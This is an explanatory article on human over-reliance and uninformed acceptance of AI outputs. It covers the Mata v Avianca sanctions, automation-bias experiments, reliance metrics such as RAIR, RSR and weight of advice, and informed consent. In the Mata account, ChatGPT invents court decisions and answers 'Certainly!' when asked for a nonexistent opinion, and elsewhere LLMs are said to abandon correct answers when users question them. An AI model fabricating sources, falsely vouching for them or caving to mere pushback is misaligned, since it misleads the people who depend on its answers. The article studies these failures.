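# Over-reliance on AI outputs and how uninformed acceptance is measured

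## What it means to rely on a machine's answer

Over-reliance on an AI system means relying on it more than its reliability warrants, typically by accepting an output that is wrong. Psychologists and engineers studied the problem in aircraft and control rooms long before chatbots appeared, and most of the vocabulary still comes from that work. Over-reliance is easily confused with two related problems. Uninformed acceptance means accepting an output without understanding it, or without knowing how reliable its source is or what follows from accepting it, even if the output is correct. Acceptance without real choice occurs when refusing is impossible, penalised or unreasonably difficult, or when the option to refuse is hidden. Accepting a machine's answer is not in itself a fault, since deferring to a better source is often sensible.

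### A brief with invented cases

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. The *Mata v Avianca sanctions order* (2023) concerns the court decisions that his lawyers cited. Several of the decisions in their filing of 1 March 2023 did not exist. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had used ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), which is an AI system that is trained on text and answers in ordinary language.

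Schwartz did search for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it. Casebriefsco's case summary, *Mata v Avianca Inc*, reports that he thought the case might be unpublished or on appeal, and "just never thought it could be made up". He also asked ChatGPT to show him the opinion, and the reply began with "Certainly!", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*. Verification means checking an output against something other than the output itself, so asking the same system again does not count. He could not have learned much from a changed answer either, because LLMs often back down from correct answers when a user merely questions them, as Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu note in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research review for Microsoft.

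Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on Schwartz, his colleague Peter LoDuca and their firm. He wrote in his opinion, summarised in Transnational Dispute Management's *Roberto Mata v Avianca Inc* (2023), that using a reliable AI tool is unobjectionable but that lawyers must still ensure the accuracy of what they file.

Schwartz did four things that everyday speech does not clearly distinguish. He accepted ChatGPT's output by adopting it as his own work. He trusted ChatGPT, meaning that he expected it to find real cases and was willing to depend on it. He relied on it, because its output determined what the brief cited. He over-relied on it, because a system that can fabricate a case did not warrant that much dependence for this task.

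Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and either can occur without the other. An employee who distrusts a tool may still have to rely on its output. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make this point in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments, and argue that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and they are wrong, and keeping their own answer when they are right and the system is wrong. People can also accept an output without relying on it, as a lawyer does when a chatbot gives citations the lawyer already knew.

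### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms that researchers still use to study automation, including *use*, *misuse* and *disuse*. *Use* is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which can show up as a failure to monitor the system or as a biased decision. *Disuse* is under-reliance, or neglect of automation that would have helped.

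Disuse often results from false alarms. Designers who set an alarm's threshold tend to forget how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and the alarm catches it every time but also sounds on one healthy flight in 100. Crews will then hear about ten false alarms for every real one. A crew that learns to ignore the alarm is making an understandable mistake.

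*Abuse* occurs when designers automate a function and managers install it without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator to do whatever the machine doesn't. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. Counts of human error therefore need careful interpretation, because the person who accepted a wrong output may hold a job that someone else arranged in a way that made checking impractical.

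### Matching trust to what a system can do

People can rely on automation too much or too little, so there must be some right amount. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, tried to identify which things must match for reliance to be appropriate. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in situations where there is uncertainty and the person stands to lose something. Beliefs about the system shape this attitude, which in turn shapes the person's intention to rely on the system. The person then acts on that intention if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust the automation but not have time to engage it.

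Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the fit between a person's trust in a system and the system's capability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the capability. In their example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of the capability, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

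Lee and See add two refinements to calibration, because good calibration on average is not enough. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. It is poor when someone trusts a system that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time. Specificity is whether trust applies to the particular function in use at that moment or to the system as a whole. Specificity is hard with a chatbot, because a single reply can contain a clear paragraph and an invented citation in the same tone.

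Lee and See also classify the information on which people base their trust as being about performance (the system's record), process (how the system works) or purpose (what its designers meant it for). Schwartz's error was largely about process. He told the court that he had thought "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere", as if it were searching a library of judgments. That assumption made his failure to find a cited case look like a problem of access rather than strong evidence that the case was fabricated.

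### Following a wrong cue, missing a silent one

Following a wrong cue from a machine is an error of commission, and missing a problem because the machine did not flag it is an error of omission. Two tendencies lead to these errors. Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. Complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system that usually works, and it mostly produces omissions. Some researchers count both kinds of error as automation bias.

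In 1999, psychologist Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago and her coauthors Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that compared people with and without an automated aid on the same events. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how eighty undergraduates each "flew" eight trials of a little over eight minutes on a desktop simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and responded when gauges went into the red. There were 100 waypoint and gauge events in all.

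Half the students had only the instruments. The other half also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the instruments never were. They set the aid to display nothing at six events and to give a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted at six others.

| Average per participant | With the aid | Instruments only |
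|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not flag | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | no directives given |
| Correct responses on the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one aided participant resisted all six wrong directives, and 23% followed every one. (Skitka's discussion also gives 65% as the aided group's accuracy on the unflagged events, which does not fit her own average; that average implies 59%. The 65% in the table is the share of wrong directives that people followed.)

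Yet the aided group did better overall. Its score almost exactly matched the reliability of the aid, which was right on 88 of 100 events. An aid can raise average performance while creating new errors, so someone who counted only the errors would misjudge its value.

The students over-relied on the aid in practice, yet they underestimated how many events it flagged. They guessed about 81% when the true figure was 94%, so by that measure they trusted it too little. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes the same gap between opinion and behaviour among professional pilots in a more realistic simulator. Virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, then said on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not sufficient grounds for doing so.

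In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found that two-person crews made no fewer errors than people working alone. Adding the word "Verify" to each directive made no difference either. Training that described the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong directives people followed from 3.84 of six under the normal instructions to 2.59, but it did not reduce omissions.

### Answer, advice, answer again

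The flight experiment could not show for certain what a student who followed a wrong directive would have done without it. The judge-advisor task, which psychologists first used to study advice between people, solves this problem by having a person (the judge) answer both before and after seeing advice from another person or a machine (the advisor).

Suppose a participant predicts that a borrower will repay, sees an AI prediction of default, and changes her answer to default because of it. If she had predicted default from the start, her final answer would still have agreed with the AI's, but that agreement would not be evidence of reliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to studies that count agreement alone. If researchers record participants' answers before showing them the advice, they can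 count how often people switch, or measure how far they move a numerical estimate toward the advice.

Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis examined, 20 had people decide in successive steps of this kind, and 20 used novices as participants. Both choices limit how well the results apply to working life, where people are often experienced and rarely write down an answer before seeing the AI's. Committing to an answer first may also make people more critical of the advice, so the task could well understate the reliance it was designed to detect.

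### What changed with large language models

A judge-advisor task needs a moment of decision, an output that is either right or wrong, and a correct answer to compare it with. A task where a system labels a scan or scores a loan application has the first two, and the researcher can usually supply the third. Conversations with an LLM often lack all three.

People question a chatbot, refine their request and ask again. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that reliance builds up over many turns, and that early replies may shape how a person frames the problem before there is any answer to accept or reject. For example, a student may write every word of an essay herself but take its whole structure from the chatbot's second reply.

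The text can also be partly right. ChatGPT's fabricated decisions in *Mata* contained the names of real judges and references to real cases, as the law firm Proskauer points out, so a reader who checked only those details would have been reassured. Ibrahim and colleagues raise the harder question of whether someone who is persuaded by an LLM's argument but rejects its recommendation has relied on it. Counting accepted and rejected outputs can't capture such a case.

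People also ask chatbots questions with no agreed correct answer, such as those about careers or relationships. Passi and colleagues observe that most, if not all, studies of appropriate reliance assume that the right answer is known and that outputs are wholly right or wholly wrong. The older methods still work where those assumptions hold. For example, a researcher can plant a false citation and see who notices, because a citation either exists or does not. But these methods cannot measure whether someone relied too heavily on a chatbot in deciding to leave a job.

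### Mistaken, uninformed, unfree

We can ask whether any acceptance of an answer was mistaken, whether it was uninformed, and whether it was free. For Schwartz, the answers are fairly clear. His acceptance was mistaken because the cases did not exist, and uninformed because he believed that ChatGPT could not make cases up. But nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone forced it on him, and the lawyers had chances to back down. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that Castel wrote the record would "look quite different" if they had come clean soon after their opponents questioned the cases.

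If *Varghese* had been a real decision that said what the brief claimed, accepting it would have been correct but just as uninformed.

National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a later case, a New York trademark suit in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a brief were invented. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. The court found that he knew, or was aware of a high probability, that working this way would produce faulty citations, and it entered judgment against his client. His acceptance of the output was uninformed even though he understood the tool's risks, because he had not read the cases.

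Keckley (2026) reports in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, but fined only two of them. The third, who was local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. He was as mistaken as his colleagues in accepting the brief, but if his account is right, he had much less opportunity to reject it.

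## When accepting an AI's answer is a mistake, and how that is counted

A person may be right to rely on a source that is more accurate than she is, even though she will sometimes accept a wrong answer. This is the main objection to counting every accepted error as over-reliance.

### Deferring to a better source

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time on a yes/no task, a person is right 70% of the time, and nothing in a case helps her tell which of them is wrong. If she keeps her own answer in some randomly chosen cases and accepts the AI's in the rest, her accuracy will fall from 80% toward 70%. If she accepts every answer from the AI, she will accept 20 wrong answers in every 100, but no other policy she could follow would be more accurate.

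Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define the rational baseline as the payoff from always following whichever does better on average, the person or the AI. People often fall short of it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, describe an experiment in which people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy on their own. The AI's accuracy was 73%, and people who saw its advice reached 69%. Accepting all of its advice would have raised their accuracy by four percentage points.

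The same experimenters also had people classify photographs of birds, with an AI that was again right 73% of the time. People scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, 17 points higher than if they had accepted all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the machine. That is only a hypothesis, but it shows why always following the better source is the best policy only for someone who can't tell its good answers from its bad ones.

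The usual definition of appropriate reliance, following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong, ignores this condition. Guo and colleagues point out that this definition can lead researchers to contradict themselves. If people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. But when researchers sort the errors, they often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, and they call this over-reliance.

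Accepting a wrong answer does not by itself show that someone over-relied on the AI. It also matters whether there were signs of the error that she could have used, and whether she could have found it with reasonable effort.

### When a check pays for itself

Checking costs time or money, and it pays only when the expected saving is larger than the cost. The break-even rule is:

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss from the error > cost of checking

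Suppose that 5% of a system's outputs are wrong, that a check catches 60% of the errors, and that an uncaught error costs $400. Checking an output then saves 0.05 × 0.6 × $400 = $12 on average, so an $8 check is worth doing. If the error rate is 2%, the saving is only $4.80, and the same check costs more than it saves. The break-even error rate is about 3.3%.

| Error rate | Average saving from a check | Worth $8? | Errors that get through, per 1,000 outputs | Total cost per output |
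|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $12.00 | Yes | 20 | $16 |
| 3% | $7.20 | No | 30 | $12 |
| 2% | $4.80 | No | 20 | $8 |

The user is better off with each improvement in the system because the total cost falls. But when the error rate drops from 5% to 3%, she sensibly stops checking, and 50% more errors get through. At an error rate of 2%, the number that get through is the same as it was at 5%.

This matters most when someone else bears the loss. If the $400 falls on a client and the $8 on the lawyer, the lawyer has no financial reason to check at any of these error rates. Sanctions and professional duties give the lawyer a reason to check. Even without them, checking was clearly worthwhile in Schwartz's situation, since looking up a citation takes minutes and catches nearly every invented case.

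The rule also needs an error rate for the specific kind of output, because an overall average can mislead. Suppose that 12 questions in every 13 are routine, with an error rate of 0.5%, and the other is obscure, with an error rate of 20%. The average is 2%, too low to justify checking under the rule. Yet checking an obscure answer saves $48 on average, while checking a routine one saves $1.20. The user should check the obscure answers and leave the rest, provided she can tell which is which. She also has to check some outputs to learn the error rates, a benefit of checking that the simple rule omits.

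People seem to weigh effort against stakes, if only roughly. Raees and Papangelis report that people are less likely to over-rely when a correct answer matters a lot to them, as with an email to a boss, than when little depends on it, as with judging the mood of a tweet.

### Whether better AI ends over-reliance

Over-reliance may become rarer as AI systems improve, because there will be fewer wrong answers to accept. Ibrahim and colleagues grant this for a system that hardly ever erred, but they argue that the errors of more capable systems are also harder to detect, because the outputs are more convincing.

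The break-even rule supports that reply. If the error rate stays at 5% but the errors become subtler, so that a check catches only 30% of them, the average saving from a check drops from $12 to $6, and the check is no longer worth its $8 cost. People may also give a better system more important work. If each error then costs $2,000, the original check is worthwhile even at a 2% error rate.

The field evidence is limited. Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, and had three language models label which ones involved over-reliance. They counted only the reports on which all three agreed. The number of such incidents rose between 2015 and 2025 as use of AI spread, and they made up a sustained share of all reports. But nobody knows how many uses of AI these reports were drawn from,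 so we can't tell from the counts whether a given use became more or less risky.

Experiments show that people sometimes fail to correct wrong AI advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants corrected wrong advice in 40.0% of cases when it came without an explanation and in 37.7% when it came with one, a difference well within chance. In both conditions, they failed to correct about six in ten wrong answers. The study did not measure how often a deployed system would give wrong answers.

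Better AI will probably reduce the total harm from accepted errors if error rates fall far enough, but people may accept a larger share of the errors that remain. In the table above, the user checks answers when the error rate is 5% and accepts 40% of the errors, but stops checking when the rate is 2% and accepts all of them. If over-reliance is defined as the share of wrong outputs accepted, it has more than doubled, even though the user behaved sensibly in both cases.

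### The standard measures

Most experiments count what people do with advice, without accounting for the effort of checking it. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) combined several of the common measures in a judge-advisor task in which 249 people worked on logic puzzles. By design, the AI's advice was right on four puzzles in each batch of six and misleading on the other two.

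Agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's answer. Switch fraction is narrower:

switch fraction = decisions changed to the AI's answer ÷ decisions where the person first disagreed with the AI

Neither measure takes account of who was right. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures in 2023 that do, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions case by case. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) concerns the cases in which the person starts out wrong and the AI is right:

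RAIR = cases where she ends up right ÷ cases where she was wrong at first and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) concerns the reverse cases:

RSR = cases where she ends up right ÷ cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong

A low RAIR means under-reliance and a low RSR means over-reliance. Both run from 0 to 1, and someone who always knew whose answer to use would score 1 on both. A study by He and colleagues found under-reliance among participants who overestimated their own performance, as the researchers had expected. These participants relied on the AI less than those who judged themselves accurately.

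For numerical estimates, researchers use weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone first guesses 400, sees advice of 600 and settles on 500, her weight of advice is 0.5. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it in full.

Weight of advice becomes erratic when a person's first guess is close to the advice, because the formula divides by the distance between the two. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) asked people to estimate the number of beans in a jar, with advice from the LLM GPT-4o. One participant first guessed 600, saw advice of 544 and then answered 4,480, which gives a weight of advice of −69.3. Bo and colleagues dropped values above 5 or below −5.

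A rate of reliance means little without its threshold, which is how far a person must move towards the LLM's advice before the move counts as reliance. If any shift of more than 1% of the distance to the advice counts, people relied on the LLM in 79.7% of these trials. For the same behaviour, the rate is 60.7% if they must move more than half way and 32.7% if they must adopt the advice almost completely.

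### Two users, one hundred cases

An example shows how the measures differ. An AI and a person answer the same 100 yes/no questions. The AI gets 80 right and the person gets 70. Both are right on 60 questions and both are wrong on 10. Only the AI is right on 20, and only the person is right on the remaining 10.

Suppose two users have this same record, and each keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it. They differ only in how they respond to the 30 disagreements. User A adopts the AI's answer in 18 of the 20 cases where it is right and in 8 of the 10 where it is wrong. User B adopts it in 14 of those 20 cases and 2 of those 10.

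| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Switch fraction | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| RAIR | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| RSR | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Final answers that are right | 80 | 82 |
| Final answers that match a wrong AI answer | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

User A's final score was the same as if she had accepted every AI answer. She kept her own answer four times, and it was right twice and wrong twice. User B followed less of the AI's good advice but rejected most of the bad, and she scored higher than both the AI and her own unaided score. Ranking the two by RAIR alone would put User A first, even though User B scored higher.

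The two scores can move in opposite directions in real experiments as well. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations with examples accepted more of the good advice, and so had a higher RAIR, than those who saw explanations listing important features. But they also accepted more of the bad advice, and so had a lower RSR, than those who saw no explanation.

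The last row of the table uses an older method, which treats any final answer that matches a wrong AI answer as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis call this the traditional view and found it in 10 of their 22 studies. For User B it gives 12 cases out of 20, although the AI changed her mind in only two. In the other ten, she had made the same mistake before she saw the advice. RAIR and RSR leave those ten cases out, which makes them fairer to her as measures of influence, but they don't show that she failed to notice ten errors.

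User A does better than User B, however, when the AI is right in nearly all disagreements. If both users' RAIR and RSR stay the same, but only the AI is right in 28 of the 30 disagreements and only the person in 2, User A would average 85.6 right answers and User B 81.2. User B scores lower because she rejects a lot of good advice when there is very little bad advice to avoid. Accepting every AI answer would give 88 right answers, more than either user. So RAIR and RSR describe how a person handles disagreement with the AI, but whether she handles it well also depends on how often the AI is right when they disagree.

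### Telling good advice from bad

User A's high RAIR and low RSR could both come from a general readiness to accept advice. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, can be used to separate that readiness from the ability to tell good advice from bad.

In this reading, accepting right advice is a hit and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm. User A's hit rate is 0.9 and her false-alarm rate is 0.8. User B's are 0.7 and 0.2. The measure of ability, called d′ (d-prime), is the distance between the two rates after converting each to a position on the normal curve:

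d′ = z(RAIR) − z(1 − RSR)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the normal curve. For User A, d′ is 1.28 − 0.84, or about 0.44. For User B, it is 0.52 + 0.84, or about 1.37. A person who accepted right and wrong advice equally often would score 0, however often she accepted it. User B is much better than User A at telling right advice from wrong, but much less ready to accept advice.

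The AI is right in two thirds of the disagreements, so some leaning toward it makes sense. If User B kept her present ability to tell right answers from wrong ones but accepted more freely, taking about 18 of the 20 right answers and 4 of the 10 wrong ones, her expected score would rise from 82 to about 83.4. User A would gain almost nothing by changing only her readiness to accept. The best score she can expect with a d′ of 0.44 is about 80.2, and she would reach it by accepting even more. Her readiness is already close to ideal given how poorly she tells right answers from wrong ones, so telling her to be more sceptical would probably make her less accurate.

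These figures depend on the assumption that the person's impressions of right and wrong advice follow two normal curves of equal width. They also come from very few cases. If User B had accepted three of the wrong answers instead of two, her d′ would have been 1.05.

If most of an AI's advice is right, people can raise a combined score for appropriate reliance just by following the advice more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on people's willingness to follow the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

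Bo and colleagues found the opposite shift when they tested three ways of making people more careful with LLM advice. The methods generally reduced over-reliance but didn't improve appropriate reliance, because people also tended to take less of the good advice. The exception was a plain disclaimer, which helped on reasoning questions but not on the jar task.

### What was there to gain

Whether a score of 82 is excellent or poor depends on what an ideal decision-maker would have scored on the same cases. Guo and colleagues therefore pair their rational baseline with an upper limit, the rational benchmark. This is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the AI's answer and the person's own first answer, and always picks the answer more likely to be right. The difference between the baseline and the benchmark is the most that anyone could gain from combining the AI's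 answer with the person's.

They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she goes with the AI when it disagrees with her. She over-relies if her level is above the ideal decision-maker's and under-relies if it is below. Guo and colleagues then imagine an ideal decision-maker who must accept as often as this person does but can choose which answers to accept. This gives two kinds of loss, each as a share of the possible gain:

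reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the person's reliance level) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best score at the person's reliance level − the person's actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from accepting too much or too little. Discrimination loss comes from accepting the wrong ones.

In the example with 100 cases, suppose the ideal decision-maker could always tell who was right. The baseline is 80, and the benchmark is then 90 because both sources are wrong in ten cases. The ideal decision-maker accepts the AI's answer in 20 of the 30 disagreements. User A accepts it in 26, so she over-relies, and User B accepts it in 16, so she slightly under-relies.

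If User A had to accept 26 answers, she could at best accept all 20 right ones and 6 wrong ones, for a score of 84. Her reliance loss is therefore 0.6 and her discrimination loss is 0.4. If User B had to accept 16, she could at best accept 16 right ones, for a score of 86, so her reliance loss and discrimination loss are both 0.4. The two users have equal discrimination losses despite very different d′ values because User A accepts nearly everything and so has few chances to choose badly.

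User A can have a large reliance loss even though her readiness to accept was close to ideal, because the two methods compare her with different people. Reliance loss compares her with a perfect judge, who would lose a lot by accepting as often as she does. The other method compares her with someone who, like her, can barely tell the cases apart and would lose by accepting less. So a large reliance loss does not by itself mean that a person should become more sceptical.

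Assuming a perfect judge also overestimates how well anyone could do. Real cases are nearly all unique, so researchers can't observe how often the AI is right on each one. Guo and colleagues used an upper estimate that treats the outcome of each case as knowable, then confirmed their conclusions with a stricter estimate that groups similar cases.

They applied the method to three published experiments. In one, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people again judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would gain little by considering their judgments as well as the AI's. No explanation or warning could have helped people and the AI together do much better than the AI alone, so the experiment was a poor test of whether the two complement each other.

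The second experiment, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People with the AI beat both people alone and the AI alone. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations failed to help because people over-relied on the AI. Participants did accept its advice more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but Guo and colleagues found that the reliance loss was very small. Nearly all the shortfall came from misjudging which answers to accept, so persuading participants to accept fewer would have done little to reduce it.

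In the third experiment, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked people whether a defendant would be arrested again. Participants did better when they gave a probability than when they had to answer yes or no. Some of what looks like bad reliance may therefore arise when people turn a reasonable estimate into a decision.

### How people and AI did together

Researchers can also compare final results instead of examining individual decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues did this with 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the systems tested predate today's chatbots, so the findings are now mainly of historical interest, but they shaped later work.

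People working with an AI did better than people working alone by 0.64 in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. But they did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.23. When the AI was better than the person, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54, whereas when the person was better, the combination did better than the person alone by 0.46.

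The shortfall was clear in tasks where people chose between fixed options. In tasks where they created something, such as text or images, there was an average gain of 0.19, but it was based on only 34 results and was not statistically significant. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

These averages fit the argument for deference, since where the AI was better, people would on average have scored higher by leaving the decision to it. But a final score does not show whether people lost points by accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice. The experiments also varied widely, and they measured performance on the task, not the value of having a person answerable for the decision.

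Later work has qualified the result without overturning it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022–23. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the original result and found that participants in most of them were not told whether their answers were right. Without this feedback, people have little chance of learning when to trust the AI. Studies with feedback showed somewhat better results, but the evidence is tentative.

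*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating successor from the same research group, covers a much larger set of 1,955 results. People with an AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 of the results also included a test of the AI alone, and in those, people with an AI fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The uncertainty ranges of the old and new estimates overlap, so it is unclear whether the shortfall has grown, but newer systems do not appear to have removed it.

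### Long text that is partly right

All of these measures work best when there is one answer to accept or reject. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to summarise her lease. The summary contains twenty claims, all correct except the notice period. She rewrites a few sentences, keeps the summary and later gives notice a month too late.

| Measure | Why it fails for the lease summary |
|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | She agreed with a reply that was 95% right, and the measure gives no extra weight to the one claim that cost her money. |
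| Switch fraction | She had no view of her own on most of the claims, so there was nothing to switch from. |
| Weight of advice | It could apply to the notice period, if she had guessed one first, but not to the rest of the text. |
| RAIR and RSR | Both need a first answer from her on each claim and a clear right or wrong for each. |
| d′ | It comes from the same counts as RAIR and RSR, so it is missing the same information. |
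| Reliance and discrimination loss | Both need her own answer, the chatbot's answer and a price for each possible mistake. |
| Comparison of final results | A late notice shows that something went wrong but not which part of the text she relied on. |

A researcher could ask the tenant for her own reading of every clause before showing her the chatbot's summary, but people don't normally use chatbots that way.

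Even when a first answer exists, the usual measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agree. Those cases can matter more with an LLM, because it gives reasons as well as a conclusion. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people looked less closely at an AI's reasoning when they already agreed with its conclusion. A person might keep a correct answer but accept a false reason for it from the AI, and neither RAIR nor RSR would change.

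Asking people how much they rely on a system cannot replace observing what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendation, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose replacements suited to how people use LLMs. For long conversations, they suggest using logs to track how much a person adopts over a session and how much each reply influences what she does next. For text that is partly right, they suggest comparing her draft with the final version. Edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, and measures of semantic similarity compare their meaning. Researchers can apply these measures to sentences and paragraphs, or record which parts of a reply she accepted.

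Such comparisons measure how much text a person adopted, which may have little to do with how much harm it did. The tenant could reword every sentence of the summary and still keep the wrong notice period, and the large edit distance might look like independence. Recording which claims a person accepted comes closer to measuring the problem, although someone must first divide the text into claims and decide which ones matter.

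For tasks without an agreed right answer, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest checking whether the person reached her goal and whether her well-being was intact days or weeks later. They would call it over-reliance if she relied on the LLM and did not get the outcome she wanted, and under-reliance if she did not rely on it and missed an outcome she would have got by relying on it.

This definition doesn't require a correct answer, but the objection about deference still applies. If a person followed good advice about a job and had bad luck, her reliance would count as excessive even if every other choice had looked worse at the time. To show that it wasn't excessive, researchers would need to find out what would probably have happened without the advice, for example by randomly choosing who gets to use the LLM.

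Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend recording whether people verify what they read, for example by clicking through to sources. They add that heavy reliance with little verification may be a warning sign even when the older measures show no problem. But under the break-even rule, not checking can be sensible when the stakes are low, so researchers would also have to record the stakes and the effort of checking.

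One proposal for measuring over-reliance on fluent, persuasive text keeps most of the strengths of the older methods. Researchers insert errors, such as a false citation, and plot how often people rely on claims against how often those claims are right. They can then see whether people accept false claims as readily as true ones, without anyone having to write down an answer in advance.

None of these proposals is a standard yet. Raees and Papangelis conclude that researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance even for simple advice, and that measures for generative AI remain largely unexplored. All of the methods measure what people do with an output, not whether they understand it.

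## Accepting without understanding, and how it is tested

A student can copy a correct proof from a chatbot and earn full marks without following a line of it. The usual measures of reliance would find no fault with her, because the answer was right. Her acceptance was uninformed because of something she failed to grasp, which can be any of three things:

- what the output says, and why anyone should believe it
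- how reliable its source is on this kind of question
- what follows from accepting it or refusing it

Schwartz misunderstood the tool he was using. The New York lawyer who relied on three rounds of AI review understood the tool but not what he was citing. An employee who sends a customer a chatbot's draft may understand both the tool and the text, but not realise that her company may have to honour the refund the draft offers.

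### A standard borrowed from medicine

Nobody understands everything about an answer they accept, so the definition of uninformed acceptance needs a threshold for how much understanding is enough. Medical ethics has such a threshold, because patients consent to operations they could not perform or fully understand.

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) define informed consent as an intentional authorisation that a patient gives with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others (chapter *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*). The patient must substantially understand both what she is authorising and that she is authorising it.

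Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in the encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent*, require a patient to understand the material information, meaning the risks and benefits that a reasonable patient needs to choose among the alternatives. They set this standard because nobody could give consent if it required complete understanding, and the term would lose its moral significance if a signature were enough.

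Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, argue that any reasonable patient would want to know if a diagnostic tool lacked evidence of accuracy, but that telling her so does not make it acceptable to use a faulty tool. Informing users about a system's reliability likewise does not replace the need for the system to work.

Which information is material can also depend on the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* contrasts the reasonable-person standard with an individual one, which covers whatever a particular patient would find relevant given her own values. A researcher using the reasonable-person standard can ask everyone the same questions, but one using the individual standard must first find out what matters to each person. For example, the researcher would need to know whether someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe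 has a nut allergy.

Faden and Beauchamp also separate understanding from disclosure, a distinction that applies to AI. A doctor having an operation she knows well can give informed consent without anyone telling her anything, and a patient who has heard every risk may have understood none of them. Similarly, a warning under a chat window that answers may be wrong discloses the risk but doesn't ensure that users understand it.

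They also distinguish authorising something from going along with it. A patient may submit to a doctor's order, much as a child submits to a punishment, without giving permission. Someone who authorises a treatment knowingly takes on some responsibility for it. People who click "accept" on a suggested text may not notice that they have become answerable for it.

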